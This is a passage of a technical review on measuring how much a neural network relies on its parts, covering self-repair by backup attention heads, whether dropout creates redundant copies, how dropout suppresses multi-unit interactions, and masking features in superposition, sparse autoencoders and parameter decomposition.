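Removing both copies does much more damage than removing one, whereas removing the head and its counterweight does no more damage than removing the head alone. The fitted drop rates also differ. If the logit belongs to the right answer and each point lowers the loss by 1, a fit to the true labels drops the counterweight, and the head then lowers the loss by the full 1. With λ = 0.5, the head gets a drop rate of 0, although removing it from the intact model raises the loss by only 0.3.

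Rushing and Nanda traced some of this behaviour to individual neurons. In the final neuron layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the most helpful neuron offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The most helpful neuron often differed from case to case. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the words examined. One drop rate per neuron would average over all these cases and might miss the neuron's backup role entirely.

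Researchers still disagree about how much of self-repair comes from backup heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that opposition between heads is already present in the intact model, and finds that all seven heads that follow its proposed rule on the name task are opposing heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds both backup and opposing heads in Pythia-410M. As researchers removed ten heads one after another, the net response from backup heads grew, and the suppression from opposing heads fell almost to zero. Both kinds of repair make a head look less important when we remove it alone, so a small effect doesn't establish that the network has a backup for that head.

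### Whether dropout creates the copies

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backup heads, since it trains a network to work with parts missing. GPT-2 was trained with a dropout rate of 0.1.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without any form of dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a baseball player played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then raised the logit of the model's original answer more than before, and later layers of neurons lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two effects together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit.

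This shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, so models trained without dropout still need the check for redundancy. McGrath and colleagues regard the result as disproving the dropout explanation, but we still don't know whether dropout strengthened the backups in GPT-2, because none of these studies trained the same model with and without dropout and counted its backup heads. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network, which would favor backups in the same way as dropout.

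Rushing and Nanda favour another possible explanation, *iterative inference*, for some of the repair. On this view, each layer improves the current guess at the next word. Several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it signals that the job is done. If we remove that head, the signal never appears and a later head does the job instead. This would produce backup heads even without random removals during training.

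There is some evidence that dropout itself adds redundancy. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* argues that a network can withstand dropout by copying one unit's information into others, but gains nothing from more copies than the drop rate requires. With a drop rate of 0.1, a mask removes both of two copies 1% of the time. At 0.3, it removes both 9% of the time, and adding a third copy would reduce the chance of losing all three to 2.7%.

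The study tested this on digit classifiers trained with drop rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some learned the true labels and others learned random ones, which they could only memorise. The study then zeroed more and more units in random order. All the networks kept nearly all their training accuracy until the share of zeroed units reached the drop rate used in training. Soon after that, the networks with random labels began to fail, as expected from the argument. The networks with true labels held up much better, and about equally well at all three drop rates.

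So the copying argument fits memorised labels better than it fits an ordinary task. The comparison also included no network trained without dropout, so it can't show how much of the robustness came from dropout.

In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained versions of the language model BERT with a dropout rate of 0.1 or no dropout. They then tried to change facts the models had learned, and tested the changes on phrasings not used in the editing. MEND, an editing method that alters the weights, succeeded slightly more often in the models trained without dropout, and the difference was statistically significant across five seeds. ReFT, which alters activations instead, worked equally well in both.

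Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout left several independent copies of each fact, so an edit could miss some. They didn't look for the copies, and the models trained without dropout were also better language models, which might itself make them easier to edit. Dropout also made no difference to edits with ReFT, which weakens the evidence for copies. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way ReFT separates its edits from the rest of the activations.

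If dropout makes a network store redundant copies of features, it should leave less room for different ones. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained small networks on three logic tasks at drop rates from 0 to 0.9 and estimated how many features each network represented. The number fell steadily as the drop rate rose, by up to half. The decline was sharp in narrow networks and smaller in wider ones. The study proposes that redundant copies used up the space, which would explain why width helped, but the feature count would also fall if the networks learned less.

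### Copies or separate contributions

Hinton and colleagues wanted dropout to make each unit useful without relying on particular other units. This differs from spreading information over copies, though the two are easy to confuse because a copy is also useful on its own. Drop rates depend on whether a unit still contributes when the others are present.

Suppose a feature is worth 1 and involves two units. If the units are copies, either one alone supplies the full 1. If they make separate contributions, each supplies 0.5, regardless of the other.

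| | Two copies | Two separate halves |
|---|---|---|
| Error added when one unit goes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Error added when both go | 1 | 1 |
| Average contribution when the other unit is kept half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fitted drop rates, λ = 0.2 | 0 and 1, in either order | 0 and 0 |
| Fitted drop rates, λ = 0.6 | 0 and 1, in either order | 1 and 1 |

The two arrangements look the same at the start of a fit from 0.5, since each unit contributes 0.5 on average, but they differ later. If dropout mainly makes copies, fitting rates to a network trained with dropout should give low rates to a different set of units on each seed and leave many useful units at high rates. If dropout mainly makes separate contributions, the same units should get low rates on every seed until λ exceeds what each unit supplies, and then they should all get high rates. A larger penalty is more likely to remove a feature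 split into halves than a copied one, because a single copy is enough to keep the whole feature.

Recent theory suggests that dropout makes hidden units useful on their own but also partly replaceable by their neighbours. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025) analyses a simplified network and finds that dropout reduces the correlations between hidden units. Units often train while their neighbours are switched off, so they learn more independent versions of the same features. The output layer averages these versions, which cancels some of their noise. This helped because the training labels were noisy. Without label noise, the best drop rate was close to zero.

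*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion from experiments on digits. It identifies sets of neurons that jointly affect the output, and reasons that a network trained with more dropout must fit the relevant information into smaller sets while also protecting it from loss. Its diagrams show a much less distributed representation in the network trained with heavy dropout. Smaller sets would fit the claim that units become more self-sufficient, and the claim about copies would be supported if there were also spare sets.

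None of this work fitted drop rates to matched networks trained with and without dropout, so neither prediction in the table has been tested directly. Nam and colleagues found that the heads that counted as helpful in Llama 3 changed greatly between seeds, as we would expect if the network contained copies. This can't be evidence that dropout caused the copies, since recent open models such as Llama are generally reported to have been trained without dropout. It seems safer to assume that any network may contain copies and to check for them.

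### Removing and masking units in groups

Removing b₁ and b₂ together shows that they matter as much as a. It is harder to know which units to remove together. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs. A computer could test all of these, but removing a pair would probably reveal little about a function shared by three name movers and eight backups. There are too many larger groups to test them all. Just the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' full account of the name task have about 67 million subsets.

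They therefore tested only a sample of the possible sets of heads. Removing random sets, or a whole class of heads at once, affected their 26-head circuit and the full model in much the same way. But a search designed to find disagreements between the two found some sets that left gaps of up to 87% of the original logit difference, which suggests the circuit was still missing something. A few successful group removals therefore do not prove that every backup has been found.

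An approach that needs less computation removes units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal does the most further damage. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* did this in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. On average, removing the five units chosen for a particular kind of scene lowered accuracy on that kind by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by over 40%. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

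Step-by-step removal can still miss copies. In the network with a, b₁, b₂ and the idle unit c, it removes a first. Removing any one of the other three then does no damage, so the copies b₁ and b₂ look the same as c until the procedure happens to remove one of them.

Gong and colleagues avoid this by starting from a group of units already known to be important. They remove that group and measure how much this increases the effect of removing each other unit. In the three-unit network, removing b₂ has an effect of 0 when the network is intact and 1 after b₁ is removed, so b₂ scores 1. Removing a has an effect of 1 in both cases, and removing c has an effect of 0 in both, so a and c score 0. The method needs only two measurements per candidate, plus two shared ones, however large the known group is.

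On the name task, this score ranked a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single removals. Holding the normalisation divisor fixed raised the figure to 98%, so the backups' response was not just a side effect of rescaling. Gong and colleagues then removed sixteen other groups of three heads at similar depths, which did similar damage. The figure for those groups was only 40%, slightly worse than chance, which suggests that the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

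They then tested whether the eight top-scoring heads were responsible for the repair. After removing the name movers, they fixed these heads' outputs at their values from the intact model, so that the heads couldn't respond to the removal. The gap between the two names shrank by a further 0.90. Doing the same to eight random heads shrank it by 0.27, with a large spread between runs.

The method is less convincing where nobody knows the backups in advance. In twelve tests on other groups of heads, the rank correlation between a head's score and how much of the repair it did averaged only 0.12. On eight other models, heads chosen by the score always did better than random ones at completing an explanation of how the model repeats earlier text, but they beat the next most obvious candidates on only five.

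We can make the same comparison with drop rates by fitting them, switching off a few of the units the fit kept, and fitting again from the same start. If the first fit of the four-unit network keeps a and b₁, switching off b₁ lowers the drop rate of b₂ from 1 to 0 in the second fit, while the rate of c stays at 1. In a deep network, switching off one small group with a single known function is better, because removing every kept unit may damage the network so badly that no backup unit can compensate.

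Repeating the fit with different seeds can suggest which units belong together. Over ten seeds, b₁ would survive in roughly half the fits and b₂ in the rest, but never both. Each would have an average drop rate of 0.5, which hides this pattern, so we need to check which units replace each other from one fit to the next. Correlated activations can also suggest candidates. In Gong and colleagues' tests, looking for heads that were active together reached 93% at finding the backups, almost as good as using the score they developed. But removing the heads chosen this way was a poorer match for removing the known backups, so correlation is better for proposing a group than for confirming it.

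Once we have a group, we can give it a single mask that keeps or drops all its units together. For b₁ and b₂ with a shared keep probability p, the objective becomes

(1 − p) + 0.4p,

plus the terms for a. Keeping the pair removes an error of 1 and costs 0.4, so the pair gets a drop rate of 0, the same as a, whatever the seed. The charge should probably apply once per group. If we charge 0.2 for every unit, a group of six copies costs 1.2 to keep and the fit drops all of them, even though losing them adds as much error as losing a.

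A shared rate applies only to the group as a whole. If we group the idle unit c with b₁ and b₂, it gets the same drop rate of 0. Removing c with both copies present, and then with only one left, would show that it contributes nothing in either case.

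## Checking for features that matter only in combination

A unit can look dispensable because a copy of it is enough, or because it works only with other units and random masks seldom keep all of them. In the toy layer, C and D add 4 points when both are kept and nothing when only one is, so with a drop rate of 0.5 they add those points in only a quarter of the masks. At that rate, an effect that needs ten units would appear in about one mask in a thousand.

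Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, argue that dropout helps networks generalise by limiting effects that depend on combinations of features. They also warn that this bias against interactions distorts explanations based on dropout.

### How quickly an effect fades

The first step is to split a function of the inputs into a sum with a term for each input alone, one for each pair, one for each set of three, and so on. Each term contains only what smaller sets cannot explain. A product x₁x₂ is purely a pair term only if the inputs are uncorrelated and both average zero. If x₁ averages 3, part of the product is 3x₂, which belongs in the term for x₂ alone.

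If masks drop each input with probability d, a term that needs k inputs stays intact only when the mask keeps all k, which has probability (1 − d)ᵏ. The theorem gives the average output over all masks as the sum of

(1 − d)ᵏ × (the term's full value) + (whatever the term still gives when some of its inputs are zero).

For a product, one zero removes everything, so the second part vanishes and the average effect shrinks by exactly (1 − d)ᵏ.

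| Inputs needed, k | Average effect left, d = 0.1 | Average effect left, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 25% |
| 3 | 73% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 66% | 6.25% |

(The paper's text gives 12.5% for four inputs at a drop rate of 0.5, but that is the figure for three.)

The steep decline applies to units that contribute only when all of them are present, not to every interaction. A and B in the toy layer also interact, but a mask must drop both to lose any of their 6 points, so at a drop rate of 0.5 they keep three quarters of those points on average.

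Libraries such as PyTorch rescale the kept values by dividing them by p, which multiplies a surviving product of k inputs by 1/pᵏ and restores its average exactly. Dropout still adds noise. With p = 0.5 and four inputs, the effect is 16 times too large in one mask out of 16 and zero in the other 15. Chang and colleagues' fit to a frozen network does not rescale, so the average effect shrinks in that case.

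Lengerich and colleagues show that dropout shrinks a k-input effect's average weight update by the same factor, so networks learn such effects more slowly. The result also holds for dropout on a hidden layer, where k is the number of units in that layer that must act together.

They describe this slowdown as balancing the growing number of possible combinations, but it only partly offsets that growth. Among 25 inputs there are 300 pairs and 12,650 sets of four. If we weight each set by its chance of surviving dropout at a rate of 0.5, the totals are 75 and about 790. Dropout therefore reduces the ratio of sets of four to pairs from about 42:1 to about 11:1.

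### What networks learned under dropout

Lengerich and colleagues fitted decision trees to a trained network's outputs to see which effects it had learned. They started with trees that have one split, which can capture only the effects of single inputs. They then fitted trees with two successive splits to what was left, and continued with deeper trees. On networks trained to compute a known product, the method became more accurate as the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000, and it never overstated the simpler effects.

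The first experiment used 1,500 samples of 25 random inputs and a target unrelated to any of them, so every effect in the trained network was spurious. In networks with 32 units per hidden layer, dropout on either the inputs or the hidden units reduced the total size of these effects, and it reduced the high-order ones most. The share due to simple effects rose steadily with the drop rate.

With 128 units per layer, input dropout was just as strong, but dropout on hidden units had only a small impact. This is possibly because a single hidden unit can compute a combination of inputs, such as "both x₁ and x₂ are high", so a mask on the hidden layer acts on the pair as a single feature.

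The next experiment added a real interaction to a task of sorting documents into 20 groups. Each document received k random numbers between 0 and 1, and if all k were above 0.5, the correct answer became a 21st group. With one added number, the networks did best at a dropout rate of 0.375. The best rate fell to 0.25 with two numbers and to 0.125 with three, as we would expect if dropout makes larger combinations harder to learn.

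The trend rests on small differences, though. For k = 2, accuracy was 40% at drop rates of both 0.25 and 0.375, and 39% without dropout. For k = 3, it was 41% at both 0.125 and 0.25, and 39% without dropout. The standard deviations across five runs were mostly one or two percentage points. The tasks also differed in the size of the new group, which contained about half of the documents when k = 1 but only an eighth when k = 3.

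The best dropout rate was zero on records of bicycle hire in New York, where demand depends on combinations of features such as the hour and the day of the week. This fits the theory, but the dataset is also large, and models trained on large datasets need less protection from overfitting of any kind.

Lengerich and colleagues also trained networks on targets meant to contain only single, pair or three-way effects. Networks with little dropout overfitted heavily by using high-order interactions, and networks with different dropout rates ended at different solutions. However, the labels on these tests are misleading. The "pair" target was sin(x₀)cos(x₁) with inputs between −1 and 1. The cosine changes little over that range, so x₀ alone accounts for about 97% of the target's variance.

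Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, was a poor substitute for dropout. It limited interactions only modestly, and stronger weight decay made the networks give the same output for every input.

### Why combinations look uncertain

Lengerich and colleagues also tested uncertainty estimates based on random masks, like those of Gal and colleagues, on networks that predicted the product of k variables, each 0 or 1. They gave the networks enough data to predict confidently for every k. When they applied dropout, the predictions barely changed for k = 1 but became uncertain for k = 4.

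Suppose, for example, that the output is 1 when all k inputs are present and 0 otherwise. With a drop rate of 0.1, the average prediction is 0.9 for k = 1 and 0.66 for k = 4, and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.23. The network is always right without masks, so the extra variance measures how many inputs the answer needs, not how much the network has left to learn.

They extend the warning to interpretability and cite *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models* as one of the uses it applies to. But all their experiments used fixed drop rates, so they did not test whether fitting a separate rate to each input removes the bias or makes it worse.

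### Interactions measured in image and text models

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, reach a similar conclusion by treating units as players who share a reward. For two units i and j, they compare the output with both present, with each present alone and with neither:

f(both) − f(i alone) − f(j alone) + f(neither).

They average this over different sets of other units and use the absolute value of the average as the strength of the interaction. In the toy layer, the average is 4 for C and D, −6 for A and B, and 0 for A and C. Partners and copies therefore both count as strong interactions, and telling them apart requires the sign of the average.

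Their proof divides the interaction between units i and j into patterns, each of which requires i, j and q other units to be present. If dropout leaves 5 of 10 other units, half of the patterns with q = 1 survive, 22% of those with q = 2 and 2% of those with q = 4. The proof assumes that most patterns push the output in the same direction. Otherwise dropout can strengthen an interaction, for example by removing a pattern with many units that was cancelling one with few.

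Zhang and colleagues then measured interactions in two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-11, trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images.

| | No dropout | Drop rate 0.5 | Drop rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, interaction strength (× 10⁻⁷) | 21.7 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| AlexNet, accuracy | 66.2% | 67.5% | 57.0% |
| VGG-11, interaction strength (× 10⁻⁷) | 9.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| VGG-11, accuracy | 61.9% | 60.9% | 28.5% |

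At a drop rate of 0.5, dropout weakened interactions by 61% in AlexNet but only 14% in VGG-11. At the same rate, it weakened them by about 35% in BERT, a language model trained to judge whether film reviews are positive. The size of the reduction evidently depends on the network, so we can't infer it from the drop rate alone.

They also gave 5% of the training examples wrong labels, which the networks could fit only by memorising them. In all three datasets, interactions were 12% to 81% stronger on these examples than on ordinary ones. This supports the idea that many of the interactions dropout removes are spurious. But accuracy did not reliably improve as interactions weakened, and VGG-11 was less accurate with dropout than without it at every drop rate tested.

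Zhang and colleagues use "order" for the number of other units present when they measure a pair, whereas Lengerich and colleagues use it for the number of inputs an effect needs. So although Zhang and colleagues find that low orders account for most of the interaction strength, it doesn't follow that networks seldom need many units at once.

### What happens when the rates are fitted

Suppose an effect needs k units, and losing it raises the loss by 1. A fit with keep penalty λ minimises

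1 − p₁p₂…pₖ + λ(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ).

Keeping all k units gives a total of kλ, and dropping them all gives 1. Keeping only some is worse than dropping them all, because it adds a penalty without reducing the loss. Keeping all k units therefore gives the lowest total if λ is below 1/k.

A fit that starts with all keep probabilities at 0.5 may not find this solution. Keeping one unit helps only when the mask also keeps the other k − 1 units, which at first happens with probability 0.5ᵏ⁻¹. The keep probabilities rise only if λ is below 0.5ᵏ⁻¹.

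| Units needed, k | Keeping all pays if λ is below | A fit from 0.5 keeps them if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

With four units and λ = 0.2, keeping them all gives a total of 0.8, which is better than the total of 1 from dropping them all. But at the start, each unit reduces the average loss by only 0.125 and adds a penalty of 0.2, so all four keep probabilities fall. As they fall, each unit reduces the loss even less, and all four end with a drop rate of 1.

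The ranking can therefore put the most important units last. The next table compares these four units with four others that each contribute 0.25 separately.

| | Four units that need each other | Four separate contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss added when one unit goes | 1 | 0.25 |
| Loss added when all four go | 1 | 1 |
| Initial benefit of keeping one unit, start at 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Fitted drop rates, λ = 0.2, start at 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
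| Fitted drop rates, λ = 0.2, start at 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The two limits on λ are known in game theory as the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value averages each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join, so each of k indispensable players gets 1/k of the reward. The Banzhaf value averages each player's contribution over every possible set of other players, weighting all sets equally, so each indispensable player gets 0.5ᵏ⁻¹. Zhang and colleagues point out that dropout with a rate of 0.5 samples sets in the way the Banzhaf value requires. The first step of a fit that starts at 0.5 therefore compares each unit's Banzhaf value with λ.

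For k = 2 the limits are the same, so Chang and colleagues' simulation with products of pairs could not have revealed the problem. A harder test needs effects that depend on at least three inputs together. *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks* (2020) provides suitable data, in which the class depends on whether the product of k inputs is positive, and no smaller set of inputs gives any information about the class. It uses k = 3, 4 and 5 and leaves out pairs as too simple.

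### Recovering the combinations

The interaction theorem alone does not show that fitted rates are wrong, because fitting can change the rates. If fitting lowers the drop rate of each of ten indispensable units to 0.01, their joint effect survives in about 90% of masks, and at a drop rate of zero the bias vanishes. But reaching rates this low is difficult.

The simplest remedy is to start with keep probabilities near 1. In the four-unit example with λ = 0.2, training keeps all four units if they start at the same probability and it is above 0.585. Li and Janson's starting value of 0.73 would keep combinations of up to seven units whenever their benefit exceeds the total penalty for keeping them, and a starting value of 0.99 would do so for combinations of several hundred.

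A high starting value can also keep units whose penalty exceeds the loss they prevent, as happened with C and D in the toy layer. Starting from 0.99, the four units survive even at λ = 0.9, where keeping them adds 3.6 to the penalty and lowers the loss by 1. This is a poor solution for someone who wants a small network, but a reasonable one for measuring reliance, since removing any of the four from the full network eliminates the whole effect.

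Raising λ gradually can again replace starting with high keep probabilities, but the probabilities climb more slowly for larger combinations. If they start at 0.5 with no penalty, the initial slope is 0.125 for four units and 0.002 for ten, so a schedule slow enough for four may be much too fast for ten.

Lowering the final λ also works, but it makes the ranking less informative. If drop rates start at 0.5, λ has to be below 0.002 to keep a ten-unit combination. Any unit that reduces the loss by more than 0.002 on its own then also gets a drop rate of zero.

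An entropy term can make the drop rates more misleading. With τ = 0.25 and λ = 0.2, each of the four indispensable units ends with a drop rate of 0.65 whatever the start, which is higher than the 0.35 that the same settings gave each of two copies. With τ = 0.1, the final drop rates again depend on the start, ending near 0.88 from a start of 0.5 and near 0 from a start close to 1.

If we know which units belong together, a single mask for the group solves the problem. The objective for the four units becomes 1 − p + 0.8p, which falls as p rises, so the fit keeps the group whatever value p starts at. Finding the group is harder, because even GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form about 17 million sets of four.

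Removing units one at a time can help find the members of a combination, because removing any one of them loses the whole effect. A unit is therefore a likely member if it has a high fitted drop rate but a large effect when removed alone. Fitting the drop rates twice, starting from 0.5 and then from 0.99, can also help, because members may have a drop rate of 1 in the first fit and 0 in the second.

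We can then remove one suspected unit and measure the others again. In the toy layer, removing C loses 4 points if D is present and nothing if D is already gone. For the copies A and B, removing A matters only after B is gone. The test can miss a combination that has a backup. If another pair of units could supply the same 4 points as C and D, removing C alone would change nothing, and we would have to disable that pair first to see that C and D work only together.

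## Choosing what to mask when features are spread over many units

A fitted drop rate describes whatever the mask multiplies, usually one unit. If a feature is a direction across many units, no single rate corresponds to it, and the fitted rates depend on how the feature is spread across those units.

### One feature in one unit or in a hundred

Suppose a frozen network passes a feature with mean 0 and variance 1 straight to its output. The loss is the squared difference between the masked output and the full output, and the penalty λ for keeping a unit is 0.05. If one unit holds the feature, dropping that unit adds 1 to the loss on average, while keeping it adds a penalty of 0.05, so its learned drop rate is 0.

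The feature can also be spread evenly over 100 units. If each activation is a tenth of the feature and each outgoing weight is 0.1, each unit supplies a hundredth of the output, and the network computes the same function as before. If the mask keeps k units, the fit's total is (1 − k/100)² + 0.05k.

| Units kept | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
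| 50 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Keeping one unit lowers the error by only 0.02, and each further unit helps less, so the best choice is to drop all 100. The network still relies on the feature as much as before, but judging by the rates, it appears to need none of these units. Removing units one at a time is no better, because each removal adds only 0.0001 to the error.

A smaller penalty helps only partly. With λ = 0.01, the best solution keeps 50 units and drops the other 50. All the units are identical, so it is random which half looks essential.

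We can fix this by masking the feature's direction. We measure how much of the activations lies along that direction and remove only that part. Dropping the direction then adds 1 to the loss and keeping it adds 0.05, no matter how many units share it. But we have to know the direction to do this.

### Rotating a layer

Rotating a layer's activations can spread a feature over many units without changing any lengths or angles. If one linear layer computes h = Wx and the next computes Vh, we can replace W with RW and V with VRᵀ, where R is a rotation. The output is still VWx because Rᵀ undoes R.

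For example, suppose unit 1 holds feature a, unit 2 holds feature b, and the output is a. The features a and b are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the units hold (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and the next layer recovers a by adding them and dividing by √2.

| Layout | Drop rates, λ = 0.3 | Drop rates, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
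| Rotated | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

In the original layout, the rates correctly show that the output needs only unit 1. In the rotated layout, the fit either keeps both units or drops both, depending on λ.

Rotating a layer's activations just before a rectified linear function usually changes what the network computes, because the function acts on each unit separately. Such a layer is said to have a privileged basis, meaning that its individual units are special directions. Many parts of a language model have no function that acts on each coordinate separately, including the running total to which each layer adds its output and the vectors inside an attention head. Drop rates learned for single coordinates there may reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Masking a whole attention head avoids this problem inside the head, but it doesn't help if several heads perform one function together.

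### More features than units

Even in a layer with a privileged basis, a network may not give each feature its own unit. It can represent more features than the layer has units by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works when the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

Researchers often study superposition in a small model that compresses its input features x into fewer hidden units, h = Wx, and reconstructs them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. *Superposition and Dropout*, a post on the Alignment Forum, trained this model to store five features in two units. When the features were sparse enough, their directions formed a regular pentagon.

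If feature 1 points along unit 1, turning it on also produces a signal of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two features. The rectified linear function removes the negative signals, and a negative constant b can remove the small positive ones. When several features are present together, their signals add up and cause errors.

The table shows how the squared length of each feature's direction divides between the two units.

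| Feature | Share in unit 1 | Share in unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 and 5 (each) | 10% | 90% |
| 3 and 4 (each) | 65% | 35% |

Each unit carries two and a half features' worth in total, however we rotate the pentagon. Two drop rates can't describe how much the network relies on each of five features. Unit 2 would probably get the lower rate whether a later layer used only feature 2 or only feature 5.

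### Whether dropout aligns features with units

Dropout masks individual units, so training with it could favour some layouts of features over others, though it isn't obvious which. If a feature is spread over n units and the drop rate is d, the probability that none of those units is dropped is (1 − d)ⁿ. At a drop rate of 0.1, this is 90% for one unit but 35% for ten. *Superposition and Dropout* offers this as a reason for dropout to discourage spreading. But a feature in a single unit disappears completely when that unit is dropped, while a spread-out feature loses only a little. If training divides the kept activations by 1 − d, spreading a feature evenly over 100 units reduces the variance of its dropout noise by a factor of 100.

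When many features share the same units, they also disturb each other. In a linear model with as many units as features, the effects of sharing balance exactly if the features are independent, with mean 0 and equal variance, so the average total error under dropout is the same for every rotation. Any preference for one rotation must therefore come from something this case leaves out, such as the rectified linear function or superposition.

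*Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked for such a preference in the same small model. The author trained many copies with two hidden units and equally important features, each present with probability 0.2, and recorded the direction of the longest feature vector in each copy. Without dropout, the directions were spread evenly around the circle. At low drop rates, they tended to avoid the units' axes, but at rates above about 0.5 they lined up with them. The effect was much weaker or absent when the features were dense, which the author could not explain. Judging by the linear case, one reason may be that a model with dense features uses little superposition.

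*Superposition and Dropout* found that features lined up with units at a lower drop rate, 0.4. Its features differed in importance, which might explain the discrepancy. With dropout, the model never stored all five features in two units. At most, it stored pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. The model also performed worse, and extra training did not close the gap. A model without dropout, trained only until it performed equally badly, showed much more superposition, so poor performance alone doesn't explain why dropout reduced superposition.

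Both posts conclude that dropout generally reduces superposition, but both found exceptions. In one of them, dropout led the model to store unimportant dense features weakly, which increased the overlap.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue instead that the redundancy needed to withstand dropout discourages units with a single meaning. They treat dropout as noise on a communication channel. If each dropout layer erases a fraction D of the units and the network stores information without redundancy, only (1 − D)ᴺ of the capacity is left after N layers. An error-correcting code can carry 1 − D of the capacity through all N layers. With D = 0.2 and ten layers, this is 80% instead of 11%. The code needs redundancy, which spreads each feature over several units. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) adopts this account for language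 models.

Marshall and Kirchner tested the theory by training image autoencoders at several drop rates and measuring how the variance of the hidden activations was divided among directions. In a highly redundant layer, a few directions have most of the variance. As they predicted, higher drop rates generally produced this pattern.

However, rotating a layer doesn't change these variances, so they can't show whether features line up with units. A layer in which several units each hold a copy of one feature can give the same result as a layer that mixes its features across all units. The experiment supports the claim about redundancy but doesn't settle the question of alignment. The two accounts may also be compatible, because a wide network could reserve several units for each feature, which the toy models were too narrow to do.

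Training with dropout therefore doesn't guarantee that units are the right things to mask. The drop rate of 0.1 used for GPT-2 is low, and in the toy model low rates pushed features away from the axes. A more direct check is to apply a random rotation to a frozen layer's activations, mask the rotated coordinates, undo the rotation and fit the drop rates again. If the network works as well with 50 of the rotated coordinates as with its 50 best units, we have no reason to think the units are natural parts of the network.

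### Masks on learned features

A sparse autoencoder tries to find the feature directions. It is a second, wider network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations h as a sum of directions, h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, with only a few of the strengths aᵢ above zero on any input. To drop feature i, we subtract aᵢvᵢ from h and leave the rest alone. With a mask zᵢ for each feature, the frozen network runs on

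h − Σ (1 − zᵢ)aᵢvᵢ,

and we can fit the drop rates as before. If the autoencoder finds the direction shared by the 100 units, the fit gives that one feature a drop rate of 0.

This approach assumes that the autoencoder has found the features the network uses. The part of h that the autoencoder fails to reproduce is never masked, so the network could rely on information in that part without any drop rate showing it.

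The result also depends on the size of the autoencoder, because larger ones often replace a broad feature with several narrow ones. This feature splitting can bring back the original problem of a feature being spread over many units. Suppose dropping a broad feature adds 1 to the average loss, and a larger autoencoder splits it into 40 narrow features, each active on a different fortieth of the inputs. Dropping one narrow feature then adds only 0.025. With a penalty of 0.05 for each feature kept, the fit keeps the broad feature but drops all 40 narrow ones.

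We can fix this by penalizing a feature only on the inputs where it is active. The penalty for each narrow feature then averages 0.00125, and the fit keeps all of them.

### Predicting how far each part can be removed

Parameter decomposition masks parts of the weights instead of the activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) divides each weight matrix into a sum of matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction of the layer's input and writes to one direction of its output. In the 100-unit example, the weights that write the feature to all 100 units form a single subcomponent. Rotating the layer changes the direction they write to, but they still form a single subcomponent.

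The original network stays frozen while the method learns the subcomponents and a function that predicts how far each one can be removed on each input:

1. Measure how strongly the input activates each subcomponent.
2. Feed this number to a small network, one for each subcomponent, which outputs a causal importance g between 0 and 1.
3. Draw a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, and multiply the subcomponent by the mask m = g + (1 − g)r.
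4. Run the network with the masked weights and compare its output with the original network's output.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the small networks to reduce the difference in output, a penalty on every g, and any gap between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

If g = 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays whole. If g = 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, so the output should stay the same however much of the subcomponent the mask removes. Training raises g when it is too low, because some masks then damage the output, and the penalty lowers g when it is too high.

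A causal importance g therefore differs from a keep probability. A keep probability of 0.8 means that the whole unit is missing on one pass in five, while g = 0.8 means that the mask never removes more than a fifth of the subcomponent. Each value of g also applies to one input, so a subcomponent needed only for questions about golf can have a g of 1 on those questions and 0 elsewhere.

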